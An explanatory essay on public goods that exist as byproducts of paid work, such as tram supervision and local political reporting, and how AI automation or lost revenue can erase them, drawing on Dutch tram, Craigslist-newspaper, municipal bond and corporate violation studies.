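# Public goods that exist as byproducts of work AI may take over

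## What is a public good that exists only as a byproduct of work?

A byproduct public good is something that benefits many people but exists only because an employer pays someone to do something else. Reporters monitor a town council while producing a newspaper funded by advertising. Teachers notice abused children while teaching. No customer buys these benefits, and budgets usually don't list them. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the paid work, or the income that supports it, the byproduct can disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

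The mechanism is older than AI, as Dutch trams show. Tram companies employed conductors to sell and check tickets, but because conductors spent the day among the passengers, they also kept order. The companies began removing them in 1963 to save money, according to *Crime prevention that works* (van Andel, 1988), an evaluation for the Dutch Ministry of Justice. Drivers took over the tickets. In 1966 stamping machines took over part of that job, and new trams with several doors further reduced contact between drivers and passengers. These changes replaced the ticket work but not the supervision, which largely disappeared. Fare-dodging and vandalism rose. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies describes a similar loss in Dutch schools that gave up their janitors and in department stores that cut staff and moved to self-service.

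The government later paid to restore the supervision. From late 1984, Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague took on about 1,200 young people, half of them previously unemployed, to check tickets, answer questions and be visible. This cost 49 million guilders a year, and about a third of that, between 14.5 and 16.5 million, came back through extra fares, fines and a small estimated saving on vandalism. The share of passengers who had seen someone attacked or harassed in the previous three months fell from 11% to 3% in a year, while the share who sometimes felt unsafe fell only from 27% to 24%.

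The company had paid the conductor to sell tickets and, to some extent, to protect its own fares and seats. Passengers also got a calmer ride, which no one had ever charged them for separately.

### The terms

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot keep non-payers from benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry uses a streetlight and national defence as examples. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally walks home in the light too. Markets supply too little of such goods because everyone can wait for someone else to pay. Order on a tram is a slightly impure example because an inspector can remove a fare-dodger, but until then the fare-dodger enjoys the calm as much as anyone.

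An externality is a benefit or harm to people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. For example, the company and the conductor made a deal about tickets, and the passenger in the third row benefited from it. Every byproduct public good involves an externality, but many externalities are not public goods. Education has large spillovers, according to a University of Hawaii textbook, but a private company can still sell it.

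Two more terms describe how the paid and unpaid outputs are related. In joint production, one activity yields two outputs, so ending the activity because of one output also ends the other. In a cross-subsidy, profit from one product pays for another that does not cover its own cost.

### Three ways a byproduct arises

Newspapers funded local reporting through a cross-subsidy. Advertisers paid them for access to readers, and the papers spent part of that money on reporters at council meetings. AI can end this arrangement, and good reporters may lose their jobs, even if AI can't do any reporting. It only has to take away the advertising revenue, for example by answering readers' questions so that they never see the page with the advertisement.

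In other work, doing the job itself produces the byproduct. A teacher who sees the same children every day will notice when one has a bruise or suddenly goes quiet. This is informal monitoring, in which people notice and report problems although their job is something else. The tram conductor did it too. AI ends this monitoring by removing the person who was there. Tutoring software might teach fractions well, but there would be one fewer adult in the room. Software could in principle detect some of the same problems, but someone would have to decide to build that in and take responsibility for what it reports, so the monitoring would no longer be a byproduct.

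Learning on the job creates the remaining kind. A senior hands routine work to a junior because the senior needs the help, and the junior gains tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and learn mostly by working beside someone who has it. Part of the benefit is private, since the junior will earn more later. The wider benefit is a pool of competent people whom other employers, clients and patients can draw on, and the firm that trained them cannot keep them to itself. AI ends this practice because the senior gets the draft from a machine and no longer needs the junior. The loss is hard to see for years because the existing seniors keep their skill until they retire.

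The remedy depends on why the good was lost. If advertising paid for it, a grant can replace that money fairly directly. If it depended on someone being present, money helps less unless it pays for a person to be there, as the Dutch cities found. If it depended on skills that a generation of workers never practiced, rebuilding them takes about a generation.

### When automation is a loss

A firm automates a job when the AI costs less than the worker. Society's sum has one more term. If the byproduct disappears, people can either go without it and lose its value or pay to have it supplied some other way, and a sensible public would choose whichever is cheaper. Automation is therefore a gain for society only if

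saving on the job > the smaller of (value of the byproduct, cost of supplying it separately).

Suppose a worker costs a firm 50,000 a year, an AI system could do the paid task for 30,000, and the worker's byproduct is worth 25,000 a year to the public. Automating the job saves the firm 20,000. If a separate service could supply the byproduct for 8,000, society gains 12,000 by automating the job and buying the service. But if separate supply costs 30,000, perhaps because the byproduct depends on someone being in the building all day anyway, it isn't worth buying. Automation then saves the firm 20,000 but the public loses 25,000, so society is 5,000 worse off.

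| Illustrative case | Firm's saving | Public's loss | Net for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supply costs 8,000 and someone pays for it | 20,000 | 8,000 | +12,000 |
| Separate supply costs 8,000 and nobody pays for it | 20,000 | 25,000 | −5,000 |
| Separate supply costs 30,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | −5,000 |

The firm saves the same amount in every row, so it automates in every row. The middle row is probably the most worrying. A cheap replacement exists there, but society still loses because the firm keeps the saving and no one in particular is responsible for paying for the replacement.

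The rule sometimes favours automation. If the AI cost 10,000 instead of 30,000, the saving of 40,000 would exceed the full value of the byproduct, and automating would be right even if the byproduct were lost permanently. If the loss is 25,000, the firm's interest and the public's diverge only when the AI costs between 25,000 and 50,000; if it is 8,000, they diverge only between 42,000 and 50,000. Cheaper AI therefore shrinks the range of jobs in which automation is a mistake, provided the byproduct's value stays the same. That value may rise as workers are replaced, since the last reporter in a county is presumably worth more to its residents than the tenth.

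The sum above assumes that society gets back the worker's whole 50,000 as a resource, which is true only if the worker finds something equally useful to do. Two papers describe problems that can arise otherwise. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the replacement of labour as a possible source of wider externalities, such as lost payroll taxes and skills that lose value across many occupations at once, but not as an externality in itself. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much because each ignores the spending that its laid-off workers withdraw from all the others. Either problem could arise from automating a job that had no byproduct, so both are additional to the sum.

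The Dutch trams show how hard it is to quantify the costs and benefits. Supplying the good separately cost 49 million guilders, or about 33 million after the extra revenue. Van Andel also counts some 21 million in saved unemployment benefits, which makes the scheme look much cheaper for the treasury. But there is no figure for the calmer rides, and van Andel describes most of the social benefits in words because they could not be priced. We therefore still don't know whether removing the conductors was a mistake.

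The public could also subsidise the firm to keep the worker. If separate supply costs 30,000, any payment between 20,000 and 25,000 would persuade the firm to do so and still cost the public less than the byproduct is worth. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, derive the general version for benefits such as social connection and political stability. Leaving aside workers' misjudgements of their own interests, the optimal subsidy equals what a worker's labour adds to the shared benefit, valued at the margin and converted into money. They doubt that a subsidy will be the right answer for long, because they conjecture that society would eventually find better ways to produce work's good side effects. They also warn that people may struggle to agree on what those effects are. Finding better ways would mean separate supply becoming cheap, which seems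 plausible for companionship and daily structure. It seems less plausible for benefits that depend on someone being there for another reason, and Korinek and Juelfs offer no cost estimates for particular benefits.

### Why the byproduct is missing from the firm's sum

The obvious explanation is that the firm does not receive the byproduct, so it has no reason to count it. A second explanation, which concerns measurement, applies even to outputs the firm wants. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a flat wage instead of paying for results. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the test covered.

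Holmstrom and Milgrom model this with a home contractor, who divides attention between something measurable, such as finishing on time, and something that no one can measure, such as care over detail. Without care, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on punctuality earn extra money, so the contractor spends every hour on it and the job is worthless. Under a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one over the other and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type has no bonus, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk. The argument depends on their explicit assumption that people will do some work without extra reward. They suggest that the same logic could explain why a magazine might pay a freelancer by the word and a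 staff writer a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about pay, so extending their argument to automation is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. A flat wage buys a person's attention for the day and leaves room for things nobody listed. A contract for an AI system looks more like the punctuality bonus, because the buyer specifies an output, tests for it and pays for it. When managers ask whether software can do a job, they describe the job using what the firm already records, so the comparison leaves out the unrecorded part.

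Firms also make this error when they bear the loss themselves. An essay republished by Stuff (2025) applies the "doorman fallacy" to AI. This is the advertising executive Rory Sutherland's term for reducing a complex job to a single task, such as a hotel doorman's job to opening the door. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service staff. Within weeks it reversed the decision and apologised, admitting to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the staff's union, call volumes were rising and team leaders had been answering phones. The bank needed what it had misjudged, felt the consequences quickly, and had a union pressing it to reconsider. When the loss falls on outsiders, the firm lacks the first two reasons to correct its mistake, and pressure to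 reconsider depends on whether the outsiders know what they used to get.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work also gives some reason for optimism. They find that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A firm could follow that advice by having AI handle the forms, which would leave employees more time for everything else. Some byproducts might then increase. But the firm has a motive to do this only for unmeasured work that it profits from, and the benefits of a byproduct public good go, by definition, mostly to others.

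### Beekeepers and the byproducts that do get a price

Some useful side effects are paid for, including some that economists assumed were not. In 1952 James Meade used orchards and beehives as an example of an externality. Apple blossom feeds the bees and the bees pollinate the apples, but he thought neither owner could charge the other, so there would be too few of both. About two decades later, Steven Cheung asked beekeepers how it worked in practice. The BBC's *What can bees teach economists about how markets work?* reports that apple growers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination, while beekeepers paid mint farmers, because mint makes good honey but doesn't need bees.

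Cheung's 1973 paper used one year of data from eight beekeepers in Washington State, and some of its tests relied on only four of them. The finding has held up on much better evidence. *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits* (Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, 2012) used an annual survey of Pacific Northwest beekeepers that began in the late 1980s. The paper estimated US pollination fees at about $350 million a year, more than the $208 million that US honey was worth in 2009.

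Their model is also a compact statement of joint production. Let b be the number of hives per acre, w the cost of a hive, and P_H and P_F the prices of honey and fruit. Someone who owned both outputs would add hives until

P_H · g′_H(b) + P_F · g′_F(b) = w,

where g′_H and g′_F are the extra honey and extra fruit from one more hive. In words, the last hive should just pay for itself in honey and fruit together. A beekeeper who owns only the honey, and receives no fee, leaves out the fruit term and stops at fewer hives. The grower's fee puts the missing term back. A firm deciding whether to keep a worker is in the position of the beekeeper without a fee.

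Fees follow the logic. Cheung found that they were lower where the crop yielded more valuable honey. Almond honey has no market, and almond growers paid an average of $188 a colony between 2022 and 2024, against $70 for other crops, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices. (Almonds also bloom early and need more colonies, so honey is only part of the explanation.)

Pollination by managed bees has a price because it is not much of a public good. Bees on a rich flowering crop mostly stay near the hive, so a particular grower benefits, and an unpaid beekeeper can take the hives away. The service can also be roughly measured, and a survey of growers in Choices (2019) found that most almond contracts set a minimum number of bees per colony. Wild insects pollinate the same crops, but the landowner whose hedges shelter them isn't paid, because no one can tell whose insects they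 are or withhold them from a neighbour. A reporter's scrutiny of the council is much more like wild pollination, because residents who never bought the paper also get a more careful council and the reporter can't exclude them.

### How researchers measure a byproduct

A public good without a price still has effects, and the usual way to measure them is to see what happens when the good goes away. Amsterdam ran a small test of this kind during the tram scheme. For three weeks, the new staff were aboard 29% of the time on one tram line and never on a second, almost identical line. Cleaners took about 15% longer on trams from the line without staff. This suggests that the staff helped keep trams clean, but van Andel gives no cleaning times from before the test, so the second line may already have been dirtier.

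Difference-in-differences deals with that problem by comparing the change in the affected place with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected place. For example, one tram line might lose its conductors while another keeps them.

| Weekly cleaning hours (illustrative) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line that lost its conductors | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Line that kept them | 42 | 50 | +8 |

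The first line needed 18 more hours after losing its conductors. The other line kept its conductors and still needed 8 more, because vandalism was getting worse everywhere. The estimated effect of removing the conductors is therefore 18 − 8 = 10 hours. Comparing the two lines only after the change would have given 8, which is too low because the first line started out slightly cleaner.

The method assumes that both lines would have changed by the same amount if the conductors had stayed on both. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the figures for the two lines rose and fell together in earlier years. The assumption is most believable in a natural experiment, where an event changes conditions in some places and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a depot fire that took away one line's conductors. If the company instead withdrew conductors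 first from lines where vandalism was already rising, the comparison would be misleading, because part of the 10 hours would have occurred even with conductors aboard.

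## How did newspapers pay for local reporting, and what ended that?

In 2000, US newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from sales and subscriptions, according to industry figures in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Readers therefore provided less than a fifth of this revenue. Classified advertisements, which were short notices for jobs, cars, homes and second-hand goods, brought in 40% of advertising revenue, or about a third of the total. People who advertised a used car were therefore helping to fund local reporting, such as coverage of the town council, though presumably that was not their purpose.

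Reporting was a fairly small part of the newspaper business. Annual spending on reporting and editing fell by $1.6 billion, more than a quarter, between 2006 and 2009, according to *The Media Landscape*, part of a report for the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. That implies newsrooms had cost around $6 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of newspapers' revenue.

### The monopoly newspaper

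Local political reporting is expensive and hard to charge for. A reporter may need years to understand a county's budget and get to know the people who write it, and this costs the same whether 500 people read the story or 50,000. Once the story is out, anyone can repeat it. The money has usually come from people who had another reason to pay. In the early nineteenth century, political parties often supported friendly papers with printing contracts and government jobs. In New York State, 22 newspaper editors were also postmasters in 1830. Advertising later replaced the party money and allowed papers to be independent.

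Advertising paid especially well once a paper had no local rival. Two papers in one town compete for the same advertisers, such as the car dealer, so they charge less for advertisements and have little money to spare. In 1920, 42.6% of US newspaper cities had competing dailies. By 2000 only 1.4% did, according to *The Media Landscape*. Between 1975 and 1990 advertising rates rose 253%, while consumer prices rose 141%. By the late 1990s the average newspaper company's cash flow margin was 29%.

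These profits let newspapers pay for unprofitable reporting. Djourelova and colleagues describe reporters as capturing part of the monopoly profit as time and money for political stories that they valued more than readers or advertisers did. Daily papers employed a record 56,900 full-time journalists in 1989. But nothing obliged owners to spend the profits on reporting. Geneva Overholser, a former editor of the Des Moines Register, recalled cutting another $63,000 from the newsroom while the paper was planning a 23.4% pre-tax profit margin for 1995. Newsroom cuts started while papers were still very profitable, so the internet can't explain all of them.

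### The loss of the classifieds

Print advertising revenue fell from $48.7 billion in 2000 to $22.8 billion in 2010. *The Media Landscape* shows large differences between categories, with classified advertising falling fastest, by 71%.

| Classified revenue ($ billion) | 2000 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 8.7 | 0.8 | −91% |
| Cars | 5.0 | 1.1 | −78% |
| Property | 3.1 | 1.2 | −60% |
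| Other | 2.7 | 2.6 | −6% |
| Total | 19.6 | 5.6 | −71% |

Newspapers could not match the prices of their online competitors. The Kansas City Star charged at least $419 for a job advertisement and $79 for an apartment listing, while Craigslist, a website for local classified ads, charged nothing for either in Kansas City. Newspapers also sold advertising on their own websites, but between 2005 and 2010 they gained only about four cents in online advertising for every dollar they lost in print.

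Craigslist, which often gets the blame for this decline, was one of several competitors. Job advertisements also went to Monster and CareerBuilder, car advertisements to AutoTrader, and small businesses' advertising to Google. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist cost local papers about $5 billion in total from 2000 to 2007, according to MediaPost's *Craigslist Costs Local Newspapers $5 Billion In Lost Ad Revs*. In 2007 alone, classified revenue was $5.4 billion below its 2000 level.

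The people placing the notices saved the same $5 billion that the papers lost. Kroft and Pope (2014), in *Does Online Search Crowd Out Traditional Search and Improve Matching Efficiency?*, found that Craigslist reduced newspapers' job advertisements and left fewer homes empty between tenants. It matched landlords with tenants better than newspapers did.

### Craigslist as a natural experiment

Craigslist matters here mainly because it opened local sites city by city, which let Djourelova and colleagues separate the effect of losing classified revenue from the internet's other effects on newspapers. It began in San Francisco in 1995, served only the Bay Area until 2000, and reached 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Because it carried no news or display advertising, each opening took away a paper's classified revenue but left the rest of its business alone.

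They digitised the staff lists of more than 1,500 daily papers from industry yearbooks for 1995 to 2010, leaving out the three national papers. About 45% of the papers had no local Craigslist site during that period and served as a comparison group. They also divided the papers by whether each employed a classified advertising manager in 2000, before most of Craigslist's expansion. Those that did ran about 35% more pages of classifieds than similar papers, so they had more to lose to Craigslist.

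In simplified form, the estimate for a given paper in a given year is

staff = usual level for that paper + national trend + β · C + γ · C · M,

where C is 1 once Craigslist has arrived and 0 before, and M is 1 if the paper had a classified manager. The full version also adjusts for population, internet access and other features of the county. β measures what happened after Craigslist arrived at papers that relied little on classifieds, and γ measures how much worse things went at papers that relied on them heavily. This is difference-in-differences with a further comparison on top. Both groups of papers had readers who were moving online, so a general shift to the internet should have affected both and would not show up in γ.

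The design would fail if Craigslist had chosen to open where papers were already weakening. Djourelova and colleagues tested for this and found that Craigslist came earlier to counties with more people and better internet access, but after accounting for those two factors, its timing was unrelated to a paper's staff or circulation. Staff numbers at the affected papers were also not falling before Craigslist arrived. The founder's lack of interest in profit also supports the design, since a company maximising revenue might have picked its markets with the newspapers in mind.

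### What the papers cut

After Craigslist arrived, the average paper lost about 1.2 of the roughly 21 positions listed in its yearbook entry, or 6%. Nearly all of the loss came from papers that relied on classifieds, which lost about three more positions than other papers, or 14% of the average entry. The yearbooks mostly list managers and editors, so these percentages don't directly measure the number of reporters lost.

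The largest proportional cut was in advertising management, at 23%. The number of news executives and editors fell by about 9%. Within that group, the average paper had 0.63 editors whose titles suggested politics or local government, and reliant papers lost 0.15 of a position, nearly a quarter. The number of sports editors did not fall. The estimated drop in entertainment editors, 0.09 of a position, is too uncertain to distinguish from either no change or the cut in politics. The evidence that managers protected sports at the expense of politics is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protected entertainment.

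Mentions of their state's members of Congress and congressional candidates also fell by about 30% at reliant papers, relative to other papers. Djourelova and colleagues then used software to sort two million articles by topic. Articles about Congress became about 9% less common at reliant papers, while sports, crime and accidents held steady. The topic built around words such as "council", "mayor" and "board" fell by only about 5%, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss of coverage of Congress than of town councils, the usual example of a newspaper's public value.

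Circulation per person fell by about 4% at newspapers that relied on classifieds, and the people who stopped reading were likely to have been readers of the news pages rather than the classifieds. Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that these people made up for it with television, radio or news websites. This means political coverage had been bringing in some paying readers, though perhaps not enough to cover its cost.

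People in affected places became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates became about seven percentage points more likely to win a primary. There was no clear effect on turnout, possibly because the readers newspapers lost were older and better educated, and would have voted anyway.

### The published version

The figures above come from a working paper. Some of the findings changed in the final version, which Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) published under the same title in The Review of Economic Studies. Butts (2025) describes the published results in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, written for Stanford's business school, where Martin teaches.

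| | Working paper, 2021 | Published version, 2025, with Butts's account |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Down 6% on average, 14% at reliant papers | Significant decline at reliant papers |
| Politics editors | Cut disproportionately | Among those cut |
| Mentions of congressional politicians | Down about 30% at reliant papers, relative to others | Down 12% on average |
| Mentions of national politicians | No significant change | Similar decline |

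The 30% and 12% figures can both be right because they measure different things. The 30% is the gap between reliant papers and the rest, according to a VoxEU summary by the same economists. The 12% is an average over all the papers, so it is the better guide to what happened at a typical paper.

The changed result for national politicians matters more for the interpretation. The working paper suggested that papers kept covering the president and party leaders because they could buy those stories cheaply from news agencies, but only their own staff would write about the local member of Congress. If national coverage fell by a similar amount, this explanation has much less support. The main result still holds, which is that papers that lost classified revenue cut staff, including politics editors, and then printed less about politics. Martin still describes the local politics desk as the first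 thing papers cut.

### Why managers cut something that hadn't changed

Craigslist didn't change the cost of covering a council meeting. If the coverage lost money after Craigslist arrived, it probably lost money before, and an owner interested only in profit would already have dropped it. So why did losing the classifieds affect the coverage?

Djourelova and colleagues argue that editors and reporters wanted to cover politics, and that monopoly profits meant owners could afford to let them. When those profits disappeared, owners stopped tolerating work that didn't pay. On this view, the public got its political reporting partly because nobody pressed newsrooms very hard to justify it.

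Another possibility is that classifieds made each reader more valuable. Suppose a politics desk costs $300,000 a year and keeps 2,000 readers who would otherwise leave. Each reader brings in $30 from subscriptions and $130 from advertising, including $50 from classifieds, which is roughly the national split in 2000. The desk then earns $320,000, slightly more than it costs. Without the classified money, each reader brings in $110 and the desk earns $220,000, so it loses $80,000 a year even though its reporting hasn't changed. A sports desk that costs the same but keeps 4,000 readers would still earn $440,000, so a manager would keep it.

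Both explanations are plausible, and the Craigslist evidence doesn't distinguish between them. If the old reporting depended on generosity, a newspaper's windfall might simply go to its owners, as some of the new income did in Des Moines. If it depended on how much revenue each reader brought in, an increase in that revenue would make the politics desk worth paying for again. In either case, owners never took into account the benefit to residents who didn't buy the paper.

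### Counting newspapers

Counting newspapers would have missed nearly all of this. Craigslist had no significant effect on how many papers operated in a county or how many pages they printed, but the affected papers had fewer editors and less political news.

Newspaper counts are nevertheless the most common way to track the decline, and the figures are getting worse. The main counts come from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports 170 closures between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 newspapers remain of the nearly 9,000 that existed in 2004. Fewer than 900 of those are dailies, even though Medill counts any paper that publishes at least three times a week as a daily.

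The number of news deserts, counties with no locally based source of news, rose by 26 in one year, the largest annual increase in at least five years. It reached 238, roughly one US county in thirteen, up from just over 150 in 2005, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025).

Closures have sped up less than the totals suggest. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, reported 136 closures in Medill's previous count, while the new figure covers fourteen months and works out to about 146 a year. The number of news deserts has risen much more sharply, probably because many counties had only one outlet left and then lost it.

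New outlets replace only some of those that close. Medill found 75 startups in the past year, and the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) counts 287 between 2022 and 2026. Most startups in the 2025 count were in cities, while many closures leave rural counties with no local news outlet. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support of local journalism, reports in *Research on Local News* that no digital startup has appeared in 90% of the communities that lost a paper.

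The bigger problem with these counts is that they give a paper with three reporters the same weight as one with thirty. By 2025 almost 40% of papers had closed, but the industry had lost more than three-quarters of its jobs since 2005, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds*. This implies that the average surviving paper has only about 40% as many employees as before. Some of the lost jobs were in printing, delivery and advertising sales, so this figure alone is a poor measure of reporting. But Rebuild Local News also counts at least 1,000 "ghost newspapers" that have lost half their staff or more, and it finds that the number of reporters per $100 million of local government spending has fallen by 67%. That last figure is more useful than the number of papers for judging how closely anyone is watching local government.

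The Southern Illinoisan has survived, with three news reporters for an area that Medill compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. It counts as a daily because it publishes online every day and prints three times a week. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work at the paper, told Medill that in outlying places such as Alexander County "no one's getting there routinely".

Counting by county also hides gaps. Kennedy (2025) objects in *Digital startups are a bright spot* that in his state, Massachusetts, one small town may have a strong news outlet while the next town has none. Medill does not count a county containing both as a news desert, even though half its town councils may meet without a reporter present.

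The counts can also overstate how much reporting has been lost. Some of the closures are mergers, and little reporting is lost when a weekly closes after it has already stopped sending anyone to meetings. A startup with four reporters at city hall might do more to hold a council accountable than several such weeklies did, but it adds only one to the total.

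## What happened in places that lost their newspaper?

Bell, California, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 people, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. In 2010 Los Angeles Times reporters examined the city's payroll and found that the city manager earned $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993. Two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, accusing them of stealing $5.5 million of public money. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, use the case as an example of what can happen when nobody reports on a town hall. The case is weak evidence by itself, because the manager's raises probably began before the paper closed and nobody has counted the towns where officials enriched themselves while a healthy local paper was publishing.

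Difference-in-differences studies that cover many closures are better evidence. The best-known of them looks at what local governments pay to borrow.

### Borrowing costs

US cities, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds. A bond's yield is the interest rate its buyer earns, so a higher yield makes borrowing more expensive for the government. Investors demand higher yields when they expect waste or know too little about the borrower. If reporters keep local governments careful, yields should rise after a local newspaper closes.

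Gao and colleagues followed daily newspapers in 1,266 counties from 1996 to 2015 and found 204 closures in counties that had three dailies or fewer. They treated a county as affected from the third year after a closure, because few people trade municipal bonds and their prices adjust slowly. They compared each bond's yield with that of a US Treasury bond with the same payments. The gap is often negative because investors pay no federal tax on interest from the municipal bonds in the study.

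| Average yield compared with Treasuries (basis points) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that lost a paper | −26.4 | +15.7 | +42.1 |
| Matched counties with no closure | −24.5 | +12.1 | +36.6 |

Most of the increase occurred even in counties that did not lose a newspaper, and the estimated effect of a closure is only 5.5 basis points. The table also shows why single cases mislead. After the Rocky Mountain News closed in Denver in 2009, average spreads on new local bonds rose by 37 basis points, but they rose by almost the same amount in the matched counties, which had not lost a paper.

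When Gao and colleagues adjust for each bond's rating, size and maturity, and for the county's income and population, they again find an increase of 5.5 basis points for newly issued bonds, and 6.4 for bonds in later trading. This is about 13% of the gap between top-rated municipal bonds and those just below investment grade. The increases are larger, at 10.6 and 9.9 basis points, for revenue bonds, which a government repays from the income of one project, such as a hospital. For general obligation bonds, which it repays from taxes, the increase was 2.1 basis points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern makes sense because lenders to a badly run hospital project can't count on taxes to repay them.

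The paper's headline cost is $650,000 per bond issue. The average issue is about $65 million, with a duration (roughly, the average wait for repayment) of ten years:

$65,000,000 × 0.10% × 10 years = $650,000.

The 0.10% is ten basis points, so this is the cost for a typical revenue bond. With the figure of 5.5 basis points for all bonds, the same calculation gives $357,500.

A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so the closure itself may not be why yields rose. Gao and colleagues test this mainly on revenue bonds. Yields rose 7.3 basis points more in counties that lost a paper than in neighbouring counties of similar population that had their own. A closure raised yields by 10.3 basis points where there had been three dailies or fewer, and had no measurable effect where there had been four or more. These tests are good but not perfect. Counties with four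 dailies are mostly big urban areas, where a closure may be a weaker sign of how the economy is doing. When they include every closure, regardless of how many papers a county had, the estimate for revenue bonds falls from 9.5 basis points to 4 and is only borderline significant.

Counting by county also misses the places where the harm might be greatest. Los Angeles County had 14 dailies, so the main analysis would not count Bell as a place that lost its paper.

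There is some evidence that governments borrowed differently after a closure. They became more likely to refinance bonds early in a way that usually loses money. The chance rose by 0.42 percentage points a year, from an average of about 3%. They also sold more bonds through negotiation with a chosen underwriter, which tends to cost more than competitive bidding. Counties that had lost a paper also had about four more government employees per 1,000 residents and collected about $85 more tax per person. This last comparison is weaker because it doesn't subtract any difference that existed before the closure, and those counties may always have had larger governments.

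Lenders may also have charged more because they knew less, even where officials behaved no worse. After a closure, prices of the same bond varied about 5% more from one trade to the next, which suggests that traders had less information.

"Closure" here also includes papers that only published less often. Of the 296 dailies that dropped out of the data, 68 shut or were absorbed by another paper, while 152 cut back to fewer than four days a week. The main results change little when the papers that cut back are excluded. The decline in reporting often started before the closure. The papers that closed had each published about 150 articles a year on government budgets, but the number fell to 130 in the year before closure and 80 in the final year.

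### Did Craigslist close newspapers?

Gao and colleagues also use the arrival of Craigslist as an instrument, which is something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. If Craigslist could affect bond yields only by closing newspapers, then any change in yields after it arrived must be due to closures.

They looked at counties within 30 miles of a new Craigslist site, leaving out the place where the site opened. A closure became 9.6 percentage points more likely in these counties, and the estimated effect of such a closure on yields was 43.7 basis points. Multiplying the two gives

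0.096 × 43.7 = 4.2 basis points.

Craigslist's arrival had an average effect of 4.2 points across all the nearby counties, most of which kept their papers. With a 90-mile radius, the result is 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues present these figures as the effect of closures caused by Craigslist and say they match the main results. But the effect of one closure is 44 to 61 points, four to six times the ordinary estimate for revenue bonds.

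This conflicts with the finding of Djourelova and colleagues that Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of papers in a county. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues, in the bond study, counted a daily that dropped to three days a week as a closure, even though the paper still existed. They also excluded observations where a closure came before Craigslist. That probably strengthens the link between Craigslist and closures, because the only closures left in the counties Craigslist reached are those that came afterwards.

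The conflict may also explain why the estimate of 44 to 61 points is so large. If lenders reacted to weaker reporting at papers that survived Craigslist, the estimate would include that reaction but assign all of it to the few papers that closed, greatly overstating the effect of each closure. Craigslist would then be a poor instrument for closures, but 4 to 6 points might still be a fair estimate of its total effect on borrowing costs. Some of that effect may have nothing to do with news, since Craigslist also helped landlords fill empty homes. The comparison with neighbouring counties is better evidence that closures affected borrowing costs.

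### Company violations

Newspapers might also restrain local companies, since local reporters are close to the employees and suppliers who know what goes on inside a plant. But economists had reasons to doubt it. Local firms buy advertising and employ readers, and earlier research had found local papers reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over toxic emissions.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) matched newspaper closures to federal penalties of at least $5,000. The data covered 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017 at 10,647 facilities, such as factories and shops, owned by 1,383 listed companies. Excluding mergers and papers that only published less often left 33 closures, which affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. In the three years after a closure, violations at these facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared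 with facilities elsewhere.

Penalties rose fourteen times as much as violations, and Heese and colleagues infer that the violations after a closure were more serious. The way they measured the two offers a simpler explanation. A facility averages only 0.16 violations a year, so most have none in a typical year. Since zero has no logarithm, they added one to each number before taking its natural logarithm. When a facility goes from no violations to one, the violations measure rises by ln(2) − ln(1), or 0.69. If the penalty is $15,000, roughly the median, the penalties measure rises by ln(15,001), or 9.62, which is about fourteen times as much.

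Now suppose that a closure makes one ordinary violation of this kind 1.58 percentage points more likely each year. The average changes are then

violations: 0.0158 × 0.69 = 0.011, reported as 1.1%

penalties: 0.0158 × 9.62 = 0.152, reported as 15.2%.

A small increase in ordinary violations would therefore produce both results. The second figure is larger because penalties are recorded in dollars. If they were recorded in thousands of dollars, the same change would be about 4.4%. Neither figure is a normal percentage change. In this example, the actual number of violations rises by about 10%, because 0.0158 is about 10% of 0.16.

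The cost estimate is just as sensitive. Heese and colleagues calculate that the average closure affects 41 facilities and adds about $1.2 million to their combined penalties over three years. That figure matches 15.2% of the average penalty, and a few huge settlements dominate that average. Cases under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, were 0.5% of violations but 24% of the penalty money. If the extra violations were ordinary ones, each closure would cause about two more over three years, with penalties totalling around $29,000.

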